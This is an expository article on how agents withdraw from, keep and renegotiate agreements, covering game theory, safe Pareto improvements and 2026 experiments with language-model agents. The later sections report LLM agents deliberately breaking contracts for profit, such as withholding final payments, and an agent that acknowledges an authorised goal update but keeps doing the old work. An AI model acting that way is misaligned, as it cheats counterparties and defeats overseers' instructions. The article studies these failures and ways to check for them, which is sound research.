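Some systems let agents withdraw without penalty up to a fixed point. Weyns and Oquendo (2019), in *An Architectural Style for Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, describe warehouses in which driverless vehicles move loads. New tasks arrive irregularly, vehicles break down and loads block paths. Each vehicle and each transport task has its own software agent. When a vehicle accepts a task, the two agents commit to each other.

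Danny Weyns and colleagues developed DynCNET for this kind of system. It extends the contract net protocol, in which agents bid for advertised tasks. After a task is awarded, the vehicle can still switch to a better task, and the task's agent can still switch to a better vehicle, until the vehicle starts the task by picking up the load.

Suppose vehicle 1 accepts a load 60 metres away. Soon afterwards, vehicle 2 becomes free 10 metres from the load. If vehicle 2 takes over, it will reach the load sooner, and vehicle 1 can take another task. Under a binding award, vehicle 1 would have to finish the trip.

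But looking for better matches takes more messages, and small changes could make two vehicles swap tasks repeatedly. Vehicles might keep leaving a load in a remote corner for more convenient tasks. Designers could reduce these problems by requiring a minimum saving before each switch and giving loads higher priority the longer they wait.

The fixed point also needs an alignment rule. Vehicle 1 might pick up the load just as the task's agent sends a message giving the task to vehicle 2. Pickup should take precedence over reassignment, because the load is already on vehicle 1. Vehicle 2 will then have made a wasted trip. If one company owns both vehicles, it bears that cost and also gets the savings from other switches. If they have different owners, the owner of vehicle 2 might want compensation.

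### Partners who have already acted

Withdrawal does more harm once partners have acted on the promise. Jennings describes an agent that delays its own work because a partner has promised useful information. If the partner drops out, the agent can't get that time back, even if it receives notice. In another case, an agent drops a task that its team still needs, and the agent that has to take over may then have to break its own promises to others. A penalty paid to the direct partner wouldn't necessarily compensate those others.

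Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which a carrier turns down a guaranteed 55 for a contract that pays 60. If the client leaves, it pays the carrier a penalty of 10, and the carrier has no other work. The carrier believes that the client's alternatives cost between 50 and 150, so it expects the client to stay. The alternatives actually cost between 0 and 100, and the client leaves whenever it finds one below 50. The carrier gets 60 half the time and 10 half the time, for an average of 35.

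A larger penalty would protect the carrier, but it couldn't make the contract good for both parties. If the carrier can still earn $w$ after the client leaves, and the client pays $c$ for its alternative, the withdrawal changes their combined outcome by

$$w - c.$$

The penalty only moves money between the client and the carrier. In this example $w$ is zero, so together they lose on average when the client leaves. More generally, suppose the carrier has given up its other offers and $w$ is no greater than the average $c$ at which the client would leave. Sandholm and Lesser prove that a contract with the right to leave then can't make one party better off than an acceptable binding contract would without making the other worse off.

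Easy withdrawal makes sense while partners can still return to their other options, but withdrawal should become harder as they lose those options. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time, mainly to stop agents from repeatedly leaving and rejoining contracts. A rising penalty could also reflect losses a partner can no longer recover. For example, a client that withdraws might owe the carrier 5 on the first day, 20 after the carrier has turned down other work, and 50 once the truck has left.

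If an agent had to pay for its partner's actual loss, it would withdraw only when it gained more than the partner lost. But a carrier whose losses were fully covered would have little reason to be careful, and might buy a non-refundable ferry ticket long before it needed one. If the withdrawal fees follow a schedule fixed in advance, the carrier bears the cost of spending too early.

High penalties can also discourage agents from giving notice. An agent that suspects it will fail may say nothing in the hope that its partner will withdraw first and pay the penalty. Meanwhile, the partner keeps spending money on work it may never be able to use. Lower penalties for early notice give the agent a reason to give notice before the partner has spent much.

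## Bargaining over a new agreement while the old one stands

An agent that is free to withdraw may prefer to stay and ask for better terms. Its partners must then decide whether to renegotiate, which means trying to replace an agreement that is still in force. Much depends on the default outcome, what each party gets if the talks fail. The old agreement might continue, the partnership might end, or the parties might fight.

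Agents often keep an agreement to avoid what would follow if they broke it. The chance to renegotiate can remove that deterrent, even if agents renegotiate only when everyone gains.

### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose two agents, A and B, review each other's code every day. Each can review carefully (cooperate) or carelessly (defect). The table shows the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
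|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent does better on any single day by defecting, whatever the other agent does, so two agents that met only once would both defect.

Agents that meet every day can do better. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of payoff tomorrow. The agents agree to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect forever after that. Cheating then gains 2 today and costs 2 on every later day, so it doesn't pay if

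$$2 \le 2(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \cdots) = \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half.

Suppose A cheats anyway. Both agents then face a payoff of 1 a day forever, and both would rather go back to 3. If they can talk, one of them will probably suggest forgetting the breach. But if A expects this, it has nothing to lose by cheating, so the threat no longer deters it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that such threats are implausible because agents that believe they can cooperate won't give up cooperation just because one of them once cheated.

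The same thing can happen in a relationship that lasts only two days. In an example from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006), two agents can choose a good arrangement worth 3 each or a poor one worth 1 each, and neither agent gains by departing from either one. A third arrangement is worth 4 each, but an agent that cheats on it gets 5. The agents could plan to use the third arrangement on the first day, followed by the good one if nobody cheats and the poor one if somebody does. An agent that cheated would gain 1 on the first day and lose 2 on the second. But if the agents can talk again on the second day, they will choose the good arrangement whatever happened before. A cheater then loses nothing on the second day, so the agents can't sustain the third arrangement on the first. Each ends up with 6 over the two days instead of 7.

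### Punishments that the injured party wants to carry out

Farrell and Maskin look for agreements that survive this problem. They consider agreements that specify what each agent does after every possible history, and in which no agent can ever gain by departing alone. Let $v_i(h)$ be the payoff that agent $i$ can expect from the rest of the agreement after history $h$. The agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if there are no two histories $h$ and $h'$ with

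$$v_1(h') > v_1(h) \quad\text{and}\quad v_2(h') > v_2(h).$$

An agreement meets this definition if the agents never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of it. Permanent defection fails this test because both agents prefer the part where they cooperate. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently published the same definition in 1989.

To repair the agreement, the agents need a punishment that hurts only the offender. After A cheats, A cooperates for one day while B defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If A refuses, it has to start the penance again the next day. B gets 5 on the day of the penance, so it has no reason to skip the punishment.

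Cheating now gains 2 today and loses 3 tomorrow, so it isn't worthwhile if $3\delta \ge 2$, or $\delta \ge 2/3$. A will also accept the penance, because refusing gains 1 today and loses 3 tomorrow. With $\delta = 0.8$, the agreement is worth an average of 2.4 a day to A and 3.4 to B from the start of the penance. Forgiveness would give them 3 each, so B would turn it down. Less patient agents can use a longer penance. If it lasts two days instead of one, the agreement works when the discount factor is at least about 0.58.

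More generally, Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient agents can sustain payoffs $(v_1, v_2)$ if they have a suitable punishment for each agent. The punishment must hold the offender below its agreed payoff even if the offender resists, and must give the other agent at least as much as the agreement does. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in the proof and gave a new proof that needs slightly stricter conditions. We can check the code reviewers' agreement directly, without the general proof.

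Some agents have no suitable way to punish each other for breaking an agreement. Suppose two firms sell the same product and agree to keep prices high. To punish one firm, the other has to take most of the sales at a good price, but the offender can undercut that price. Farrell and Maskin calculate that patient firms can share the largest possible profit only if each gets at least about 32 percent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing, no renegotiation-proof agreement does better than playing each round independently.

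Weak renegotiation-proofness also admits some bad agreements. "Always defect" passes because it has no better part for the agents to switch to. Farrell and Maskin define a strong version, in which no part of the agreement is worse for both agents than some other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. The one-day penance passes this stricter test if the agents are patient, but in some games no agreement does. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that either definition suits groups of three or more, where some members could make a side deal without the rest.

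Farrell and Maskin assume that an old agreement has no force once the agents replace it, but they also describe work by Peter DeMarzo in which any agent can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. An offer of forgiveness is then worth little, because the injured agent can change its mind. Under this rule, patient agents can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

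Designers could apply this by letting agents renegotiate future work but not the penalty for a past breach. The companies' ledger in the section on unfinished obligations is more lenient because it allows a creditor to waive a breach. Waivers are useful when a closed road delays a delivery, but a debtor that expects one has less reason to deliver on time.

### Worse terms for the party that has already paid

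Renegotiation can also favour the party that has less to lose if the talks fail. Suppose a supplier agrees to build a buyer a custom tool for 80. The tool costs 60 to build and is worth 100 to the buyer, so each would gain 20. Nobody else wants it. Once the supplier has built the tool, the buyer withdraws and asks for a new price. The supplier can't recover the 60, so it would rather accept any positive price than keep the tool.

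Suppose the parties split the gains from a new deal evenly. If a deal is worth $S$ in total and the default outcome gives them $d_1$ and $d_2$, party 1 gets

$$d_1 + \frac{S - d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

Here $S$ is 100 and both defaults are zero, so the new price is 50. The buyer gains 50 instead of 20, and the supplier loses 10 after paying for the work. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it won't build the tool, and then each party loses the 20 it would have gained.

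The supplier is safe if the buyer can't withdraw. The default is then the old agreement, which gives the supplier 80 and the buyer 20. These shares add up to the full 100, so the parties have nothing left to bargain over. A withdrawal penalty fixed in advance also protects the supplier if it is more than 30, because the buyer gains only 30 by reopening the price.

But keeping the old agreement in force can cause hold-up too. In the closed-road example, the carrier can't meet its deadline and needs the buyer to confirm a later one. If lateness is expensive, the buyer could demand a large discount in return. An extension written into the original agreement would prevent this.

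### Improving the outcome without agreeing on a winner

Parties may also reject a deal because they disagree about what will happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve. A player gets 5 if it dares and the other swerves. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, a deal would have to give them 10 in total to satisfy both, but no outcome gives them more than 8.

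The players can still agree to replace the whole game with a less harmful one:

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare with one another as before. If the players treat the two games the same way, they will make the same choices and neither will be worse off. The players produce the new payoffs by committing to lotteries and side payments. Some of these use an extra option that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, which player 2 would never choose without a side payment.

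A change like this is a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if that is true however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, adapt the definition to owners who act through computer programs. Let $p$ be the pair of programs the owners would otherwise use, and $U_i(p)$ the payoff to owner $i$. A transformation $f$ of the programs is a safe Pareto improvement if

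$$U_i(f(p)) \ge U_i(p) \quad\text{for every pair } p \text{ and every owner } i,$$

and at least one owner does strictly better for some pair.

### Programs that renegotiate

In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, the owners choose their programs at the same time, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule for proposing improvements. The proposed outcome must be at least as good for both owners as the default outcome. Program A deals with program B as follows:

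1. It checks whether B is also a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out the default outcome, which is what would happen if both ran their default programs against each other.
3. It compares its own proposal for improving on that outcome with B's.
4. If the proposals are the same, it plays its part in the improvement.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If B is not a renegotiation program, it runs its default program against B.

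In their example, two AI assistants, A and B, have to arrange a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, slot 2 is worth 1 to A's owner and 3 to B's, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Each owner expects the other's assistant to give way, so A's default is "always slot 1" and B's is "always slot 2", which results in no meeting.

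| A proposes | B proposes | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| slot 3 | slot 3 | they meet in slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| slot 1 | slot 2 | no meeting | 0, 0 |
| slot 3 | slot 2 | no meeting | 0, 0 |
| slot 3 | nothing, because B doesn't renegotiate | no meeting | 0, 0 |

In the third row, either proposal would have been better for both owners than no meeting, but the proposals had to match exactly. If B's default had been to accept slot 1, the default outcome would have been a meeting in slot 1. Any other slot would have been worse for A's owner, so the programs would have kept slot 1.

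Adding the same renegotiation rule to both owners' programs is a safe Pareto improvement, because the rule only replaces the default outcome with one that is at least as good for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each owner can use some renegotiation program without expecting to do worse. If the proposals match, the owner gets at least what its default would have earned, and if they don't, it gets the same as its default. The proof assumes that each owner is certain the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

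### Choosing among improvements

The second row of the table shows that renegotiation can reproduce the original dispute. Each owner wants a different improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If A accepts slots 1 and 3 and B accepts slots 2 and 3, they meet in slot 3. If B instead accepts all three, both programs accept slots 1 and 3, and a selection rule picks slot 1 because it is better for A's owner and no worse for B's. The owners have to share a selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they needn't disagree over which one, because an owner who prefers a different rule can get the same results as under that rule by changing the set its program accepts.

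Their main theorem concerns the lowest payoff each owner could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one owner without being worse for the other. Under the theorem's assumptions, each owner is willing to use a program that helps guarantee both owners at least this minimum. In the meeting example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so each owner's minimum is 1.

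The guarantee can be modest. *Update for readers*, a plain-language account of the theorem, describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. For each country, one efficient outcome gives the whole territory to the other, so each country's minimum is zero. The theorem rules out the war but doesn't guarantee either country any land.

To reach the minimum, each program adds fallback outcomes to its set. These raise the other owner's payoff to that owner's minimum if necessary, but no further, so they don't reward holding out. Each program has to read the other's set before adding a fallback. Otherwise, the selection rule might pick the fallback when the sets already shared an outcome that the program's own owner preferred.

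The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time and can read each other's programs exactly. The selection rule must not make anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that are better for both. An indifferent owner must choose the program that accepts more outcomes. Each owner must also be certain that the other's program won't respond to an added fallback by accepting less.

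*Update for readers* now calls the argument for the last assumption "pretty questionable", following an objection by Lukas Finnveden. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the published program offers its fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively that program bargains. The other owner therefore has little to lose by accepting fewer outcomes and holding out for a better one. The theorem is still valid, but owners may have good reason to doubt its assumptions. DiGiovanni suggests offering the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it, but he hasn't yet confirmed that this works.

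Adding rounds of renegotiation may still leave both owners barely above the minimum, even if the assumptions hold and every round improves on the one before. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen when each owner believes the other will concede almost everything in the last round, and so offers very little itself.

### Whether a safety net invites harder demands

A better default outcome makes failure less harmful, so it may encourage agents to demand more. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and a conflict would leave each at −50. A believes B is certain to accept an even split and has a 70 percent chance of accepting 20 if A demands 80. Demanding 80 would give A an average of $0.7 \times 80 - 0.3 \times 50 = 41$, which is less than the 50 from an even split, so A proposes the even split.

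Now suppose both have programs that replace the conflict with an outcome worth zero to each. A now expects 56 on average from demanding 80, so A demands it. If A is right about the odds, B's average payoff falls from 50 to 14. B would do better to refuse this replacement if A would then go back to asking for half.

DiGiovanni replies that B should join only if A's demands don't depend on whether B joins, a condition he calls participation independence. The renegotiation programs described above meet this condition because they use the same default program whether or not the other side renegotiates. So A can't demand 80 only from those who have accepted the safety net, and if it demands 80 from everyone, some will fight.

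This protects B from losing by joining, but not from the effect of A's expectations. If A expects nearly everyone to join, it may demand 80 from everyone. Joining then gets B 14 on average instead of −1, but B would have had 50 if A had never expected a safety net. DiGiovanni describes a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which would rule this out by requiring A's demands to be the same as if A had known in advance that B wouldn't join.

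Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to meet the stricter condition. Owners who fix their demands before anyone thinks of a safety net would meet both conditions, but those who already know about renegotiation programs may struggle to show that they didn't count on one.

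## How language-model agents keep and revise agreements

Bargaining theory assumes that each party works out in advance what the other will do if they reopen the terms. Language models now do this consistently enough to reproduce the hold-up problem in experiments.

### When the buyer can reopen the price

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a game much like the custom-tool example. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants it. The agents played under several arrangements, including these three:

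- With no contract, the buyer names a price and the seller accepts or refuses.
- With a binding option, the buyer may buy at $15,000, and otherwise there is no sale.
- With a renegotiable option, the buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer a different price.

The table compares the agents with people who played a similar game in a 2011 experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

| Arrangement | Agents: seller adapts | People: seller adapts |
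|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 42% |
| Renegotiable option | 0% | 67% |
| Binding option | 100% | 91% |

The sellers were right to be cautious. When Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit.

In another version, the seller named the price. Every seller then adapted the product when there was no contract, but none did under the renegotiable option, which was meant to protect that investment. With the figures above, a seller who adapts under the option keeps $7,000 after costs, because the buyer uses the option and pays $15,000. If the seller doesn't adapt, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller can charge $10,000.

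The agents met only once, so they had no reputation to lose, and the human figures come from a separate experiment. Still, the difference between agents and people matters to anyone who reuses human contracts for agents. Hoppe and Schmitz think people treat a signed price as a benchmark for what they are owed, even when the other side is free to ignore it, but these agents did not treat it that way.

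### Contracts that agents broke for profit

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tests how agents write and keep longer contracts. A customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients spoil and some orders arrive short. Only the caterer knows how likely these problems are.

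Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six versions of the task. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the contracts could not be expected to benefit both sides. In the four easier versions, every pairing's contracts were good for both sides on average. In the two most uncertain versions, this was true of only three of the nine pairings in one and seven in the other.

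None of the contracts included a contingency clause, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, although such clauses would have made better contracts possible. The agents added these clauses when the researchers prompted them to, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

Sajja and Zimmermann compared the agents with a simple program that starts with a high target and gradually lowers it. At round $t$ of $t_{\max}$, the program's target is

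$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + (\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 - (t/t_{\max})^{1/\beta}\right),$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is its opening target, $\eta_{\min}$ is what it would get without a deal, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it concedes. With $\beta = 1$, an opening target of 100 and a no-deal value of 40, it accepts anything worth at least 70 halfway through. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer just above its target. The agents' contracts tended to be worse than the program's, especially when the task was uncertain. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because the researchers ran it with many different minimum targets and plotted its best contracts against the agents' averages.

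Sajja and Zimmermann studied whether agents keep contracts by giving the agents 180 ready-made contracts and pairing them with programs. One program kept its side of the contract unless the agent broke it first. The table shows how often agents broke contracts with this program, and why.

| Role | Model | Games in which the agent broke the contract first | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
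|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | 66% | 7% |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | 32% | 18% |

A planning failure means the agent intended to comply but ran out of ingredients or money, or didn't do what it had planned. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the breaches by reading the agents' reasoning in a single pass, so the last three columns are approximate. They also leave out 63 of the 162 breaches by GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, because those had no usable reasoning.

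Most customers that broke the contract did so knowingly. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food. That payment is due in the last week, so the caterer has no later delivery to withhold in response. GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied unless its partner broke the contract first. Agents broke contracts about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

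The agents were instructed only to maximise their own payoff. Telling them not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3 and 13 percent. It also reduced their payoffs, and caterers' payoffs ended up well below the compliant program's.

Sajja and Zimmermann allowed no messages after the contract was signed and leave renegotiation for later work. This makes some of the breaches hard to judge. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. If it could have asked for a higher price or paid a penalty to leave, it might have given notice instead. But a customer that already has all its food could only use renegotiation to avoid some of its debt. The collaboration-contract experiments did allow amendments, but the agents rarely completed one.

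### Formal terms and ordinary language

When a program carries out a contract automatically, the parties have fewer chances to break it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write such contracts themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, so each may need the other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

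Each model played against a copy of itself. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Without contracts, they broke 32 percent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B. The other models were GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-235B and two Llama models, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

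Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the formal version, a judge model turned their conversation into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to accept the list, and a program then made the payments. In the natural-language version, the conversation was the only record of the contract, and the judge reread it at each move to decide whether the contract covered that move.

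On boards where neither player could finish alone, the results were:

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Formal | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Natural language | 46% |

The natural-language contracts did worse than no contract. The players needed help with four squares in all, and the formal and natural-language contracts each covered about 2.6 on average, so the players had to make further deals during the game. They made about 1.4 deals per game with formal contracts but only 0.7 with natural-language ones. If each deal covered one square, the totals would be 4.0 and 3.3 squares.

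The agents seem to have overestimated what their natural-language contracts covered. When they refused a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason they didn't need another deal 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for formal contracts. Some of the advantage of formal terms may therefore come from having a clear list to check rather than from automatic payment. A team could get that benefit by listing what its agreement covers and comparing the list with what the job needs.

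Wyse and colleagues expect formal terms to work less well when agents can't foresee every outcome. Their experiment doesn't show which kind of contract is easier to revise, because the board never changed during a game and they leave renegotiation for later work.

### An update that one agent ignores and another never receives

*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which goals, team members and lines of authority can change partway through a task. In its example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorised update changes their task to delivering bottled water, though they must still keep off a protected route. Agent A receives the update and replies "Understood" but continues the repair. Agent B is out of contact and also continues the repair.

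Both agents are doing outdated work, but they need different remedies. B needs the message, while A already has it and needs to change its plan. If both eventually deliver the water, a report that covers only replies and final results would hide the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore record four events separately:

- The update reaches the agent.
- The agent acknowledges it.
- The agent adopts the new goal.
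- The agent passes the update on to a teammate.

An acknowledgement changes nothing else in the simulation, so a coordinator that waits for ten replies before starting the new agreement could still have ten agents working under the old one. It would be safer to wait for each agent to confirm that it has stopped the old work, as the parked robots do in two-phase commit.

An agent can also change too much. If its goal really has changed but a forged message says that the protected route is now open, the agent should adopt the new goal and keep following the old restriction on the route. The simulation includes both forged and authorised messages.

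Kim and colleagues tested a guard that makes an agent send any waiting updates to its teammates before continuing its own work. The team completed all four test settings with the guard and one with the baseline. The test shows that task order can matter. Because each team had only one language model, running locally, and two scripted teammates, the test doesn't show how well a whole team of models would adapt.

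### Knowing whom to trust

A group that votes on a new agreement may include a member that gains from blocking it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) studies whether agents can learn to work around such a member. Five agents negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, with four options for each issue. A deal needs the support of four of the five agents. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The same five agents play 20 games, each with up to 15 rounds.

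After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the agents counted good and bad behaviour, and a formula turned the counts into scores. In the second, they followed a fixed list of criteria, and in the third, they chose their own. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, depending on the method and model.

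This knowledge alone didn't help much. The table shows how often groups running on Grok-4.1-Fast reached a deal when the agents chose their own criteria. Hard bargainers are honest agents that hold out for better terms.

| What the agents had | One hard bargainer | Two hard bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| Trust scores | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Trust scores and instructions for using them | 68.5% | 53.5% |

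Sarker and colleagues checked whether the instructions helped only by improving the scores. They gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, this raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. The gains disappeared when every score was the same, so the agents needed both useful scores and a way to use them.

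Gemini-2.5-Flash benefited less from the instructions, although it produced the most accurate scores. Of the four other model versions tested, some often accepted deals worse than no deal, and the others already reached agreement more than 94 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

Some failures came from faulty reasoning about the voting rule. Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and they could pass it without the saboteur. But some honest agents voted no because they expected the saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded that the deal would fail anyway. A program that counts votes could correct this by telling each agent how many more yes votes the deal needs.

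### Restraint at the wrong time

Agents sometimes have to change their behaviour together without a formal agreement. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Ayush Chopra, 2026) describes six AI agents that each run a fishing company and share one stock of fish. Every round, each company decides how many boats to send out. The fish recover slowly, so the stock collapses if too many companies fish heavily.

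In the baseline, agents shared their decisions and the reasons for them. They drove the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200 in the first few rounds. Most then cut back, but at different times, and one agent's heavy fishing could undo the others' restraint. For example, suppose the stock grows by 100 fish a round, a cautious agent catches 10, and an aggressive one catches 60. Six cautious agents catch 60 in total, so the stock recovers. If one turns aggressive, they catch 110 and the stock shrinks. If a different agent turns aggressive each round, the stock never recovers, even though every agent can be cautious most of the time.

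Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose that agents also share how their decisions would change if conditions changed. They call these statements sensitivities. A fishing company might state that it can keep its fleet small if others do the same. A separate program run by each agent combines its neighbours' sensitivities and updates a few shared quantities, such as a sustainable quota. If $\theta_i^t$ stands for agent $i$'s version of these quantities in round $t$, $s_j^t$ for the sensitivity from agent $j$, and $N_i$ for agent $i$'s neighbours, then

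$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^t + \operatorname{Agg}_{j \in N_i}(s_j^t).$$

The function $\operatorname{Agg}$ can be a numerical average or a language model that summarises written statements. Each agent sees the updated quantities before its next decision, so it can cut back at about the same time as the others instead of reacting a round later.

In Chopra's 35-round run, agents using the protocol depleted the stock just as badly at first, but then let it recover.

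| | Baseline | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock after the crash and any recovery | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

The article gives one set of figures and doesn't report how much they vary between runs. The earlier paper averaged five trials, each with 12 companies over eight seasons, and found a smaller benefit. The protocol improved a measure of sustainability by 25 percent and kept the stock viable for two more seasons, but the stock still collapsed. In a simulated supply chain where customer demand suddenly doubled, the protocol reduced total costs from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. The agents in these trials ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

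Chopra and colleagues assume that agents report their sensitivities honestly and all act in step, but reporting a sensitivity doesn't commit an agent to act on it. A company could offer to fish less if others did, wait for them to cut back, and then send out more boats. The catering experiment suggests that agents told only to maximise profit might well do this. A binding version would turn each statement into a conditional commitment, with a penalty for any company that exceeded its quota after the others had cut back.

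### What a checking layer can catch

A checking layer is a program that inspects messages or actions before they take effect. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) built one for negotiations over the A2A protocol. It rejects a message that breaks a fixed rule, such as an offer with the wrong turn number, and returns it to the sender with an error. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the layer marks the message as suspicious but still delivers it.

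In Albayaydh and Zhao's main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other valued B twice as highly as A. Their combined value would be highest if each took all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods evenly would give them 75 percent of that maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small Llama models. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum reached in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

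| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% (10) | 76% (9) |
| Fixed message format | 76% (15) | 84% (7) |
| Fixed format and checks | 78% (8) | 83% (6) |

With the fixed format, the agents always reached agreement, so adding the checks couldn't raise the agreement rate. The checks made results less variable, mainly for the weaker model, but had little effect on the average. Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than an even split, because an offer can follow every rule and still be inefficient. A planned test with three agents failed before it reached the version with checks, with the agents succeeding in only one of 24 attempts.

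An auction in the same study shows another limit. The winner paid an amount set by the other bids, so each agent did best by bidding what the item was worth to it. The item was worth 90 to the winner. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The right agent won every time, but the checks could not detect the inaccurate bids because only the bidder knew what the item was worth to it.

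These tests covered how agents negotiate but not whether they keep the agreements they reach. The other experiments suggest how a layer could respond to each kind of failure once an agreement is in force.

| Failure | What a checking layer could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the current terms | an action that conflicts with clearly written terms | a mistake that breaks no rule, such as refusing a deal the agent needs |
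| Acting on outdated terms | a request marked with an old version | work that never passes through the layer |
| Knowingly breaking the terms | a payment or delivery that is missing when due | a plan to break the terms later |

To catch these failures, the layer needs the terms in a form a program can check. That looks feasible for simple contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann used Gemini 3.6 Flash to translate the catering contracts into structured terms, and a manual review found no errors in the final agreements. The layer must also track which agreement is in force, or it might enforce the old rules against an agent that has correctly adopted the new ones.

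Detecting a breach doesn't undo it. A layer could detect that a customer had withheld the last payment, but the caterer would still be short of money. Wyse and colleagues' formal contracts make payments automatically, which avoids this problem unless a player runs out of chips. For the catering contract, a third party could hold the final payment from the start and release it once the meals arrive. The parties would then need a rule for disputed deliveries, and the customer would have less money available while the payment was held.
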